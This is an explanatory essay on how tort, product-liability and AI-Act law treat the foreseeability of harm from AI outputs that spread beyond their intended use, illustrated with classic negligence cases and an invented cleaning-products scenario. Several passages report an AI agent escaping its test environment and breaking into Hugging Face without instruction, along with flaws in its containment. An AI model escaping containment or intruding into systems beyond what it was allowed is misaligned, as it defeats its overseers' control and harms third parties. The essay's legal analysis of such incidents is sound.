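# Foreseeability and liability for AI outputs that travel beyond their intended use

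## How AI outputs leave their intended setting, and which law applies

Liability for AI outputs is the body of law that determines who must pay when an AI system's output harms someone. An output can be text, an image, computer code, a recommendation, or an action the system takes through other software, such as placing an order or deleting a file. Every such system has an intended use, which the company behind it describes in its instructions, terms and marketing. Outputs often leave that setting when people copy them, strangers act on them, or other programs pick them up. The person harmed may live in another country and may never have heard of the company.

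When that person sues, the company's natural defence is that it could not have foreseen what happened. Courts take this defence seriously because much of the relevant law holds a company liable only for harm that was "reasonably foreseeable". But what has to be foreseeable (the harm, the use, the victim, the place) differs between branches of law.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, expects businesses in the supply chain to divide AI losses mainly by contract, according to the law firm summary A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the taskforce by Lavy, Munden and colleagues in July 2026, sets out how English law handles unintentional harm. People outside a contract have to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation.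 *AI and Tort Law* explains that tort matters most to people who had no earlier legal relationship with whoever ran the system.

The UKJT statement is an informed prediction that binds no court. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that Vos conceded few cases have yet reached the courts. The prediction is probably a good one, because English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

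### Four ways an output travels

The simplest way an AI output leaves its intended setting is through repetition. For example, someone asks a chatbot about a local doctor, gets a false story about a criminal conviction, and posts it, and a news site copies the post. Each new audience adds to the damage, even though people have only passed the output on.

Someone outside the conversation may also rely on an output that the deployer never meant for them. For example, a bank's assistant gives a customer the wrong figure for a company's debts, the customer forwards it to a cousin, and the cousin buys the company's shares and loses money because they believed the figure.

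Sometimes a user turns an output against someone else. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes from another person's photographs. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson considers a terrorist group that repurposes a model to find recruits. In both examples, a person chose the harmful act, and the AI company will argue that this choice breaks the link between its conduct and the injury.

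The last way an output can leave its intended setting is through an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, accounts or other software. An agent can act in settings where nobody directed it to act. OpenAI reportedly disclosed in July 2026 that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses this episode alongside the UKJT statement. Henderson's analysis, from three years earlier, rested on the stated assumption that language models "do not take autonomous actions in the world", but companies now sell agents to do this.

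A single output can travel in several of these ways, one after another. The underlying technology makes this likely. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article on tort and foundation models (large, versatile models that other companies build on) describes these models as able to function as "speakers, tools, and agents".

### The parties

The developer builds the model or system. The deployer is the business or public body that uses it under its own authority, such as a shop that adds an assistant to its website. The user types the question or sets the task. The third party is someone harmed who neither used the system nor had a contract with its developer or deployer.

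Often one developer trains a general-purpose foundation model and another builds an application on top of it. On A&O Shearman's account of the UKJT statement, the developer of a narrow tool, such as software that helps radiologists read scans, may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because people can use the model in so many ways. This is uncomfortable, because the company with the best overall view of its model's errors also has the best argument that it could not have predicted any one accident. Application developers and deployers become what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", liable to those below them in the chain and often unable to recover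 the cost from those above.

European Union law defines similar terms in its own way. The EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses "provider" instead of "developer". The term covers a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A shop that commissions an assistant and brands it as its own may therefore be both a provider and a deployer. A private person who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer.

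The AI system itself is never a party. Air Canada once argued that its website chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity, and the argument failed. On the UKJT's view, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises, an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for one as an employer is for an employee. Vicarious liability requires another person who committed the wrong. By contrast, Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) proposes that the United States treat whoever has the most control over an AI agent as its principal, and hold that principal responsible for everything the agent does, because software has no private purposes of its own. If American courts accepted this, the foreseeability of an agent's behaviour would matter far less there than in England.

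### Where liability comes from

A defendant is liable in negligence for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom they owed a duty of care, even if the two had no contract. Mondaq's *Common law and the evolution of negligence claims* describes the British judge Lord Atkin's "neighbour principle", under which people must avoid acts that they can reasonably foresee would injure those closely and directly affected. Foreseeability matters at more than one stage of a negligence claim, and for AI it may decide the whole case. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT, which thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from a system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

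Two further kinds of claim deal with false statements. Defamation protects reputation, and the defendant must have published the statement. For AI text, the UKJT would count anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya reports that a company is more likely to count as a publisher if it reviews outputs by hand before they appear, or if it deliberately uses the system to publish to the public. Negligent misstatement protects people who suffer loss because they trusted a careless falsehood. The statement must belong to a legal person, and A&O Shearman expects courts to attribute a chatbot's answers to the business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. In the United States, Henderson pointed to additional obstacles for claims over AI speech: the First Amendment's protection of free expression and, for some system designs, Section 230, a statute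 that shields online services from liability for other people's content.

Product liability is strict, so the injured person need not show that anyone was careless. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, with some help from presumptions where the technology is hard to explain. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. "Information" does not, so it is unclear whether the directive covers a system whose only fault is a wrong answer. Any natural person who suffers damage can claim, so a bystander has the same right as a buyer. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that are not used for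 professional purposes at all. Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from harm to the claimant's person or property, does not qualify. Foreseeability still matters because a court must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use" when deciding whether it is defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and products already on the market stay under the older directive of 1985. England's equivalent is much narrower because, according to A&O Shearman, it generally applies only where the AI forms part of a physical product.

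Unlike all of these, the EU's AI Act places duties on companies before anyone comes to harm. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU where the system's output "is used in the Union". An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU also proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but dropped it, so an injured person in Europe must rely mainly on product liability and national tort law for compensation.

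### What "reasonably foreseeable" means

The phrase describes an objective judgement. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, examines how it works in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. Under the *Restatement*, courts decide whether someone was careless by weighing the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm against the burden of taking precautions. Zipursky explains that because of the word "foreseeable", a court considers how likely the accident would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, rather than how likely it actually was.

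A defendant is not excused for overlooking a danger that a reasonable person would have recognized. Not knowing how likely an injury is may not be an excuse either, because reasonable care sometimes includes finding out. For a company about to release an AI system, that presumably means testing it. An injury can be foreseeable without being probable, and even a small chance of a very serious injury can be enough to call for precautions, particularly cheap ones.

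Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the conduct, so they have to put aside the hindsight that makes the path to an accident look obvious. A developer that releases a model is held to what a reasonable developer would have known on that day. When it releases the next version, it must also take into account every incident that has become public since, so it becomes harder to argue that nobody had seen such an accident before.

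None of this settles what a reasonable person must foresee. The *Restatement*'s drafters warned of "uncertainty about what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time". Much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Lior observes that experts have long predicted that AI systems will sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend, but that the particular failure is extremely hard to predict. Lior would have courts describe the risk broadly, because companies know of the problem and sell the systems anyway, and a narrow description would let them escape liability every time. That worry is fair, but a broad description raises an equally real one. If it is enough to foresee that an AI system might somehow hurt somebody, the test no longer excludes anything.

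### An invented example: the cleaning products

The following case is invented. A retailer in Oregon puts an assistant on its website for its customers. The assistant runs on another company's general-purpose model. A customer asks whether two cleaning products, one containing bleach and the other an acid, can go in the same bucket. The assistant wrongly answers that they can, though the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The customer posts the answer on a forum as a tip, and a household-advice website reprints it. Some months later, an AI agent that a different firm uses to plan its cleaning jobs retrieves the page and copies the tip into the day's instructions for one of the firm's cleaners in Belgium. The cleaner follows them, and the gas injures the cleaner's lungs.

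The output travelled first when it was repeated, then when a stranger relied on it, and then through an agent. No user used it to harm anyone, but the customer would have done so if they had known the answer was false and posted it to hurt people.

Almost everyone involved can say "we could not have foreseen that", but each would mean something different. The model's developer would mean the use, since it sold a model that can do nearly anything and had no particular reason to think about bleach. The retailer would mean the victim and the place, because it built the assistant for its own shoppers. It can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, since it sells the products and a wrong answer about mixing them is the first mistake one would test for. The customer and the website would say that they expected human readers, who might have checked the label. The company that built the cleaning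 firm's agent would say that it could not predict which of the web's many bad pages the agent would pick up, though it could clearly predict that the agent would encounter bad pages.

The cleaning firm is the least able to rely on the argument, at least under English law. An employer in England must provide a safe system of work and cannot delegate that duty. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UKJT considers such an employer likely to be liable for this kind of harm even if it was not careless in allowing the AI to be used. A Belgian court might apply different rules.

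Whether the retailer could have foreseen the harm depends largely on how the harm is described. It was entirely foreseeable that someone would follow the assistant's advice and breathe in the gas, but not that this person would be a cleaner in Belgium relying on another company's software, or at least nobody in Oregon would have listed that as a risk. Under the AI Act, the retailer may also have to explain whether an answer it gave to one customer in Oregon is an output "used in the Union".

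## What has to be foreseen, and by whom

Suppose the injured cleaner sues the Oregon retailer for negligence, and the retailer argues that it could not have foreseen the injury. A court may have to consider that argument three times. It may ask whether the retailer could have foreseen danger to someone like the cleaner, which helps decide whether the retailer owed the cleaner a duty of care. It will ask how likely and how serious the danger looked beforehand, which helps decide whether the retailer breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care. If it did, the court still has to decide which consequences the retailer is liable for. This limit, called the scope of liability ("proximate cause" in most American courts, "remoteness" in English ones), also depends on what was foreseeable.

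In American state courts, the judge rules on duty, while breach and proximate cause normally go to the jury, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). A company that persuades the judge it owed no duty can therefore end the case before a jury hears how it built or tested its system.

### Duty and breach

The best-known American case on duty began at a Brooklyn railway station in 1924. Two railroad guards dislodged a man's parcel while helping him onto a moving train. The parcel was wrapped in newspaper, and nothing about it showed that it contained fireworks, which exploded on the rails. The shock knocked over some scales many feet away on the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for another train.

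In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad Co* (1928), New York's highest court rejected Helen Palsgraf's claim by four votes to three. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that people owe a duty only to those a reasonable observer would have seen were at risk. The railroad's guards may have been careless with a passenger's parcel, but nothing suggested that dropping it could hurt a woman so far away. William Andrews, in dissent, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable dangers. He would have treated Palsgraf's distance from the accident as a question of proximate cause, to be decided partly by fairness and practical good sense.

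The disagreement matters a great deal to third parties. Under Cardozo's rule, a deployer owes a stranger nothing if only its own customers were foreseeably at risk, even if it admits that its assistant gave a careless answer. Under Andrews's approach, the stranger's claim at least gets past the question of duty.

American courts have never agreed on whether duty should depend on foreseeability, or on what has to be foreseen. The *Restatement (Third)* advises judges to leave foreseeability out of the duty question, and courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have done so, but most state courts have not. Jonathan Cardi's survey of all the American jurisdictions, which Abungu relies on, found that nearly equal shares of courts emphasise the foreseeability of the harm, of harm to the particular plaintiff, of the risk, or just "foreseeability" in general. Courts in two states could therefore disagree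 about the same chatbot's mistake because their legal tests differ, even if they agree on the facts.

Breach is less contentious. Courts judge it by the danger the conduct created, regardless of the outcome. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They will owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of accidents. By the same reasoning, a developer can be careless in releasing a model even if it could not have predicted who would be harmed or how.

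### How courts describe the harm

Most of the difficulty lies in the scope of liability, and three accidents, one in Australia and two in Britain, show why.

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where a repair company was welding. The company's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, and resumed it believing that oil on water would not catch fire. Molten metal then apparently fell on floating cotton waste, which set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

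In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators were not liable for the fire. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable, but a defendant who could foresee one kind of damage is not liable for a different, unforeseeable kind. The decision replaced an older English rule that made a careless defendant liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not.

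The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won. Their evidence was different, and the judge in their case found that a fire was possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the Privy Council held that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a real, if small, risk of fire, and that a reasonable person does not ignore such a risk without a good reason. The operators had no good reason, since stopping the spill was easy and would have saved their own oil. The wharf's owner had avoided this argument because if the engineer should have foreseen a fire, so should the people welding above the oil, and under the law of New South Wales at the time, their carelessness would have defeated the owner's whole claim.

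In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside. The lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and suffered severe burns. The explosion was not foreseeable, but the House of Lords still held the Post Office liable because burns, the injury the boy suffered, were a foreseeable result of a child playing with a paraffin lamp.

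In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten cyanide. A minute or two later, the heat changed the cover chemically and released water, which turned to steam and threw the liquid over Doughty, who was standing nearby. No one then knew the material could do this. The Court of Appeal accepted that a falling cover might splash someone, but Doughty lost because the court refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash.

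Hughes and Doughty were both burned in a way nobody expected, by something everyone knew could burn people. It is hard to see why Hughes should recover damages and Doughty should not, except that the judges described the two accidents differently.

| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Description the court preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* | Damage to a wharf from spilled oil | Damage to a wharf from burning oil | Narrow, so no liability |
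| *Hughes* | Burns from a paraffin lamp | Burns from an explosion of paraffin vapour | Broad, so liability |
| *Doughty* | Burns from liquid leaving a vat | Burns from a chemical eruption | Narrow, so no liability |

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)* limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Its drafters call this the "risk standard" and illustrate it with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone. The gun's weight broke the toe, and an unloaded gun would have been just as heavy, so the hunter is not liable for that injury.

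Under this standard, a court must first identify why the defendant should have acted differently. The retailer should have tested what its assistant said about mixing its own products because somebody might follow a wrong answer and breathe in toxic gas, as the cleaner did. The fact that the cleaner worked in Belgium has no bearing on that danger. The standard prevents either side from picking whatever description of the risk suits it, but some doubt remains about how broadly to state a risk, and the drafters leave the close cases to juries.

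### The argument that nobody can predict an output

AI companies can argue that nobody is liable for harm caused by an AI system's output, because a defendant is liable only for harm that someone could have predicted, and nobody, including the developer, can predict a particular output. If this defence worked, it would apply to nearly every case.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) reports Curtis Karnow's view that autonomous robots interact with their surroundings in such complex ways that neither their actions nor the resulting harm is foreseeable in the sense the law requires. According to Abungu, Yavar Bathaee asks how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what the system's own builders could not.

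Developers can predict how often a model will make a given kind of error, even though nobody can predict most individual outputs. For example, they can test a model on ten thousand questions about medicines and measure how often it gets the dose wrong. Similarly, an insurer can price fire insurance quite accurately without knowing which houses will burn down.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that negligence requires the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the particular injury or the way it happened. Developers and deployers know that their systems will make errors, and they usually know what an error would do. For example, a diagnostic tool will misread scans, and an autonomous car will hit things. Anyone who relies on such a system is knowingly taking a risk, which negligence law has always been able to handle.

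The cases mostly support this. *Hughes* did not require anyone to foresee the explosion. The English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which covers dangerous things that escape from a person's land, is similar. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but need not have been able to foresee the mechanism. American courts have accepted some very strange mechanisms. In *Bunting v Hogsett*, which Abungu cites, a collision with a passenger's train sent a railway engine round a circular track, and it hit the train again. The court held that the passenger's injury was foreseeable. Gabriel Weil, who also argues for strict liability in some AI cases, wants courts to apply proximate cause similarly, so that a developer is liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even though the specific harm was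 not.

So the general defence fails, because it uses "predict" in two senses. A narrower defence remains available for cases like *Doughty*, in which nobody could have known about the type of danger involved. Herbosch concedes that AI might one day behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm becomes unpredictable, but sets this aside as a problem for future "strong" AI because existing systems only perform specific tasks with readily identifiable dangers. That was already doubtful in 2025 and looks more so now. The agents that Abungu lists as already available include one that books flights and others that operate whatever websites and desktop programs the user has. Such an agent might do roughly the same range of harm as a person with a computer. These harms are familiar enough (deleted records, misdirected payments, leaked secrets) that their category is rarely unforeseeable in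 the way that the eruption in *Doughty* was, but their range is far wider than Herbosch assumed.

The UKJT's statement concerns breach, while *Hughes* concerns scope of liability, so the two conflict only in appearance. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises the statement as accepting that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. In *Hughes*, the Post Office workers had already been careless by leaving lamps where children could reach them, so it did not matter exactly how a lamp caused burns. If a programmer could not have anticipated a failure, and no ordinary precaution would have caught it, the programmer may not have been careless in the first place. An AI company will therefore do better to argue that it took every reasonable precaution than that the accident was bizarre.

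### Unpredictability as a choice

Abungu accepts that AI agents are hard to predict but argues that this should not help the companies that build them. The argument starts from abstraction, the practice of specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Andrew Selbst and two colleagues, whose work Abungu builds on, give the example of a coffee machine. An engineer who specifies it as a machine that takes in water and beans and produces coffee has decided to leave out where the beans come from.

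According to Abungu, AI developers make the same sort of "abstraction choices". They could use decision trees, whose steps a person can read, but they use transformers, the large networks behind current language models, because these are more accurate. When they train by reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the system find its own way to obtain it, so they give up the ability to say how it will handle every situation. Abungu argues that because developers accept opacity and unpredictability in exchange for performance, they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defense against the people their systems injure.

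Abungu considers three replies. The first is that opacity is a property of complex systems. The second is that companies cannot have chosen to ignore opacity, because they spend heavily on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Abungu answers that developers who disregard known risks are still making a choice, and that interpretability research mostly tries to repair a problem after developers have put performance first. The third reply is that the whole industry builds systems this way. Abungu correctly answers that courts have long held that an industry's custom can itself fall short of reasonable care.

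The answer about opacity is weaker. Nobody knows how to make a general-purpose assistant out of decision trees, so the alternative to an opaque assistant is usually no assistant. A company can still fairly be held responsible for choosing to sell one, but that choice is not like leaving out a safety catch to save money. The argument also has a gap, because choosing an unpredictable design does not make its consequences more foreseeable. It is a reason for the developer to bear the loss whether or not it could foresee the harm, and Abungu acknowledges that many of the usual arguments for strict liability apply here too.

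The reform that Abungu proposes is more modest than this reasoning might suggest. It covers only claims against developers, only personal injury, and only agents that can carry out many steps with little or no supervision. It has three parts:

- Courts would keep the existing rules where these already favour the injured person. Abungu gives Oregon as a state whose courts effectively presume a duty, so the retailer there could not expect to win at that stage.
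- Elsewhere, judges would decide duty by broad category. They would treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's agent ("misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). In Iowa and Nebraska, where judges presume a duty but policy arguments can displace it, only extraordinary reasons such as national security would suffice.
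- Juries would continue to decide breach and proximate cause on the detailed facts.

The change would matter most in states such as New York, where judges examine the particular circumstances before recognising a duty. Abungu imagines a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the error. In New York, this argument might succeed before trial. Under the proposal, the family would establish a duty by showing that the agent malfunctioned and a person died, but would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

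But the developer could make the same argument at the proximate cause stage. Abungu notes that a claim can fail there if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, and sees no need to change this because juries seem to treat both sides fairly. The benefit for claimants would therefore be mainly procedural. They would reach a jury, probably after obtaining the developer's test records. That could help them a lot in AI cases, where the defendant holds nearly all the evidence about what was foreseeable.

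### Descriptions that cover everything

Deciding duty by category raises again the worry that a broad enough description excludes nothing, and Abungu's category is nearly that broad. It is hard to think of a way an agent could injure someone that would not count as misuse, malfunction or misalignment.

Abungu responds that duty is only the first requirement and that the facts still matter afterwards. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two tort scholars whose criticism Abungu discusses, have a deeper objection to leaving foreseeability out of duty. They argue that making people pay for injuries they could not foresee will not make them more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu grants that this has some force but replies that compensating the injured is also a purpose of the law, and that developers might respond to this liability by building more transparent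 systems.

The risk standard offers a better answer than either of these. A claimant who alleges carelessness has to say what the defendant should have done, and the purpose of that precaution determines how the harm is described. Suppose a retailer's assistant gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer crashes their car on the trip. The retailer would be liable for the wasted gas but not for the crash, because the reason to get opening hours right is to avoid annoying people and losing sales, not to prevent road accidents. The broader description "harm from a wrong answer" would cover the crash too.

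This works less well if the claimant says the company should never have released the system. Every injury the system causes is then among the risks that made the release careless, and the description is as broad as it can be. But the claimant then has a much harder task at the breach stage, which is to show that the system's combined dangers outweighed all its benefits. Few claimants could show that for a widely used general-purpose model.

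### A rare error in a billion answers

A danger can be foreseeable and still be too small to require any precaution. American courts often assess this with a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York Harbor. Failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Herbosch applies this to AI agents, arguing that it may be reasonable to rely on one as it is if more training or oversight would cost disproportionately more than the improvement is worth.

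Scale makes a large difference here. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant gives a billion answers a year, that one in every 10 million is dangerously wrong, and that each dangerous answer causes $50,000 of harm.

- Expected cases: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100
- Expected harm: 100 × $50,000 = $5 million

If a $1 million precaution would prevent all of these cases, leaving it out is careless by Hand's test. The precaution would be worth its cost even if it prevented only a little over a fifth of them.

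The low chance that any given answer would cause harm, 1 in 10 million, does not help the developer, because the expected harm per answer is half a cent and the precaution costs only a tenth of a cent per answer. The precaution looks too expensive only if the developer compares the cost of protecting everybody with the risk to one person. Nobody could have named the victims in advance, but if the errors are independent, the chance that a billion answers would harm nobody is about 1 in 10⁴³.

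Precautions can have other drawbacks, and the calculation should include them. If a safety filter also blocks one harmless answer in every thousand, users lose a million answers they wanted. Even a filter that catches every dangerous answer would do more harm than good if each lost answer was worth more than $4. Herbosch makes a similar point about software that reads medical scans, which is of little use if it raises too many false alarms. But Keating objects to reasoning about physical injury in this way. In Keating's view, people have a duty to avoid physically harming others as far as they reasonably can, and savings elsewhere do not release them from it.

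The formula also assumes that somebody knows the numbers. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million error at least once, a developer would have to check about 30 million randomly chosen answers, so even a careful developer might not know about the error at release. But dangerous answers are concentrated in subjects such as medicines, chemicals and electrical repairs, and a developer that focuses its tests there should find them much sooner. Ordinary use would reveal the error too. After the first 30 million answers to the public, there is a 95% chance that at least one person has come to harm, and about 97 of the 100 expected cases are still to come. A developer that gives people no way to report injuries will miss this, and a court would probably not consider its ignorance reasonable.

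If a small deployer uses the same assistant for 20,000 answers a year, its expected harm is $100. It cannot be careless for failing to spend $1 million, though it might be for failing to add a warning that costs almost nothing. So a developer can be careless for leaving in place an error that a deployer could reasonably tolerate. This would not help the retailer in the cleaning example much, because people who visit a shop that sells bleach ask far more questions about bleach.

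### Whose foresight counts

Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so the same accident can be foreseeable to one company in the supply chain but not to another.

Herbosch gives developers two main duties, to build reliable software and to tell deployers how to use it reliably. A developer should find out how well its system does its intended job, which is harder than it sounds because performance can be measured in many ways. A missed tumour is generally worse than a false alarm, so a single accuracy score can hide the errors that matter most. The developer should also warn deployers that the system will make mistakes, and keep accurate logs of its performance. According to Mandagere, the UKJT recognises that even the developers of a machine-learning system may not know how it came to work as it does, and suggests that courts will concentrate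 on what developers do control, mainly their training data and testing.

A developer can also misjudge its own product. According to UK Human Rights Blog, OpenAI's position on the Hugging Face break-in appears to be that it underestimated its models' hacking abilities. In the blog's view, OpenAI may not have been negligent under English law if the flaw in its containment software was not reasonably evident, but the publicity may make later escapes foreseeable. However, an underestimate is a good excuse only if reasonable testing would have led to the same underestimate.

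Developers of foundation models have the strongest argument that they could not foresee a particular use, and the UKJT mostly agrees, but it leaves room for a duty where foreseeable harm follows from a foreseeable use. Mandagere connects this with *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending California case in which the claimants say that ChatGPT contributed to Mr Raine's suicide by encouraging his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. That reply may help OpenAI show that it took care, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that it had not anticipated users in such distress.

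The UKJT suggests that an application developer that has issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to owe a duty of care, which seems to penalise responsible behaviour. A&O Shearman traces the idea to *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively maintained cryptocurrency software owed duties to the owners of the currency. The firm doubts that this will stop developers issuing updates, because failing to fix a danger could itself be a breach and makes an injury more likely. A safety update is also good evidence that the developer knew about the danger it was meant to fix.

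Deployers know less about the model and much more about the setting, including who their customers are, what those customers ask, and what happens if the answer is wrong. Herbosch expects a deployer to choose a system that suits the task, supervise it, and reconsider its decision as experience accumulates. The UKJT lists similar obligations for professionals. According to A&O Shearman's summary, a professional who fails to check a new AI system properly or to oversee its output will probably be in breach. A professional may also be negligent for not using AI if a competent colleague would have used it. The UKJT's example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available tool could have detected.

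Human oversight only partly addresses foreseeable errors, because its own failures are foreseeable too. People who watch a machine do routine work lose concentration, and those who see too many warnings begin to ignore them. Herbosch would therefore slightly relax the standard of care for deployers who supervise repetitive tasks. If courts did this, they should expect more of developers, because a developer that relies on a tired human to catch its system's mistakes can foresee that some will get through. The UKJT's test for narrow medical tools is already a step towards this, because one of its factors is whether radiologists would find the errors difficult to detect.

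Foresight hardly matters for some deployers. An NHS trust, like an employer, has a duty it cannot delegate, so in the UKJT's view it could be liable to patients for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep them safe. It would then have to try to recover some of the money from the tool's developer.

Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports the UKJT's conclusion that a careless user of AI is also likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. If the careless user is the victim, a court can reduce the damages. The UKJT mentions users who ignore instructions or fail to step in when errors first appear, and it thinks such reductions are most likely in commercial settings. A claimant in England today would not lose everything by admitting that the danger was obvious, as the welders' employer in Sydney would have. Someone using a chatbot at home will often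 have had no way of knowing that an answer was wrong, so a court should expect little of them.

As systems become more autonomous, users have less control, and responsibility tends to move towards the companies that build and deploy them. Pinsent Masons reads the UKJT as saying that greater autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely. A&O Shearman cites a different passage, where the UKJT accepts that courts may find it difficult to impose liability on AI providers at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both readings can be right, because when no human is involved in a decision, there is nobody else to blame for it, but the developer also has a better argument that it could not have foreseen that kind of act.

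The UKJT compares AI systems to children to address the idea that a system's own decision might relieve its developer of responsibility. According to Mandagere, courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain of causation, even when the act was deliberate. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but adults know from experience with children roughly what an eight-year-old might do with a paraffin lamp, while a developer has no comparable experience of a new model until it has tested it.

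Much will therefore depend on records of testing and use, most of which the defendant holds. The UKJT thinks a court may view the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically if the developer should have recorded a system's inputs and did not. Mandagere describes this as a way of filling gaps in proof of causation. It is an open question whether English courts would do the same for foreseeability, against a developer that kept no record of the errors its users reported.

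## Outputs that strangers repeat or rely on

In the cleaning example, the retailer's wrong answer reached the cleaner only because a customer, a website and another company's AI agent each copied it. Long before software could generate text, judges set limits on when a statement's author is liable for harm caused by its repetition, and those limits depend on the kind of harm. For damage to reputation, the author is usually liable if they should have expected the repetition. For lost money, the author must also have had a particular audience and purpose in mind. The rule for physical injury is closer to ordinary negligence.

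### Repetition in defamation

English courts once limited a speaker's liability for harm caused when someone else repeated the statement. In *Ward v Weeks* (1830), Weeks told Bryce that Ward was a rogue and a swindler. Bryce repeated this to a supplier, who then refused to give Ward credit. Ward could not recover the loss from Weeks, because Bryce had chosen to pass the story on and nobody had asked him to.

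The modern rule is stricter. Under section 576 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the edition that American courts still use for defamation, the first publisher is responsible for loss caused by someone else's repetition if the repeater had a legal privilege to repeat the statement, the publisher authorised or intended the repetition, or the repetition "was reasonably to be expected". The repeater is normally liable as well, even if they name their source, so the injured person can sue both.

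In *Slipper v BBC* (1991), the Scotland Yard detective Jack Slipper complained that a television film about his failed attempt to bring the train robber Ronald Biggs back from Brazil made him look a fool. The BBC had shown the film to journalists before the broadcast, and Slipper also claimed for the harm done by their newspaper reviews. The Court of Appeal refused to strike out that part of the claim, because a jury might find that the BBC should have foreseen that reviews would repeat the film's defamatory meaning. Lord Justice Bingham observed that defamatory statements spread beyond their original audience and do harm there.

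In *McManus v Beckham* (2002), the owners of a memorabilia shop alleged that Victoria Beckham had told customers that an autograph of her husband, David Beckham, was fake. They said their trade collapsed after the press reported the remark. The Court of Appeal allowed them to claim for the effect of the press reports. Lord Justice Waller asked whether a reasonable person in her position would have recognised a significant risk that the press would repeat the remark, in whole or in part, and so increase the damage. Showing that the remark had caused the reports was not enough, because a speaker may have no reason to know that the press will repeat their words.

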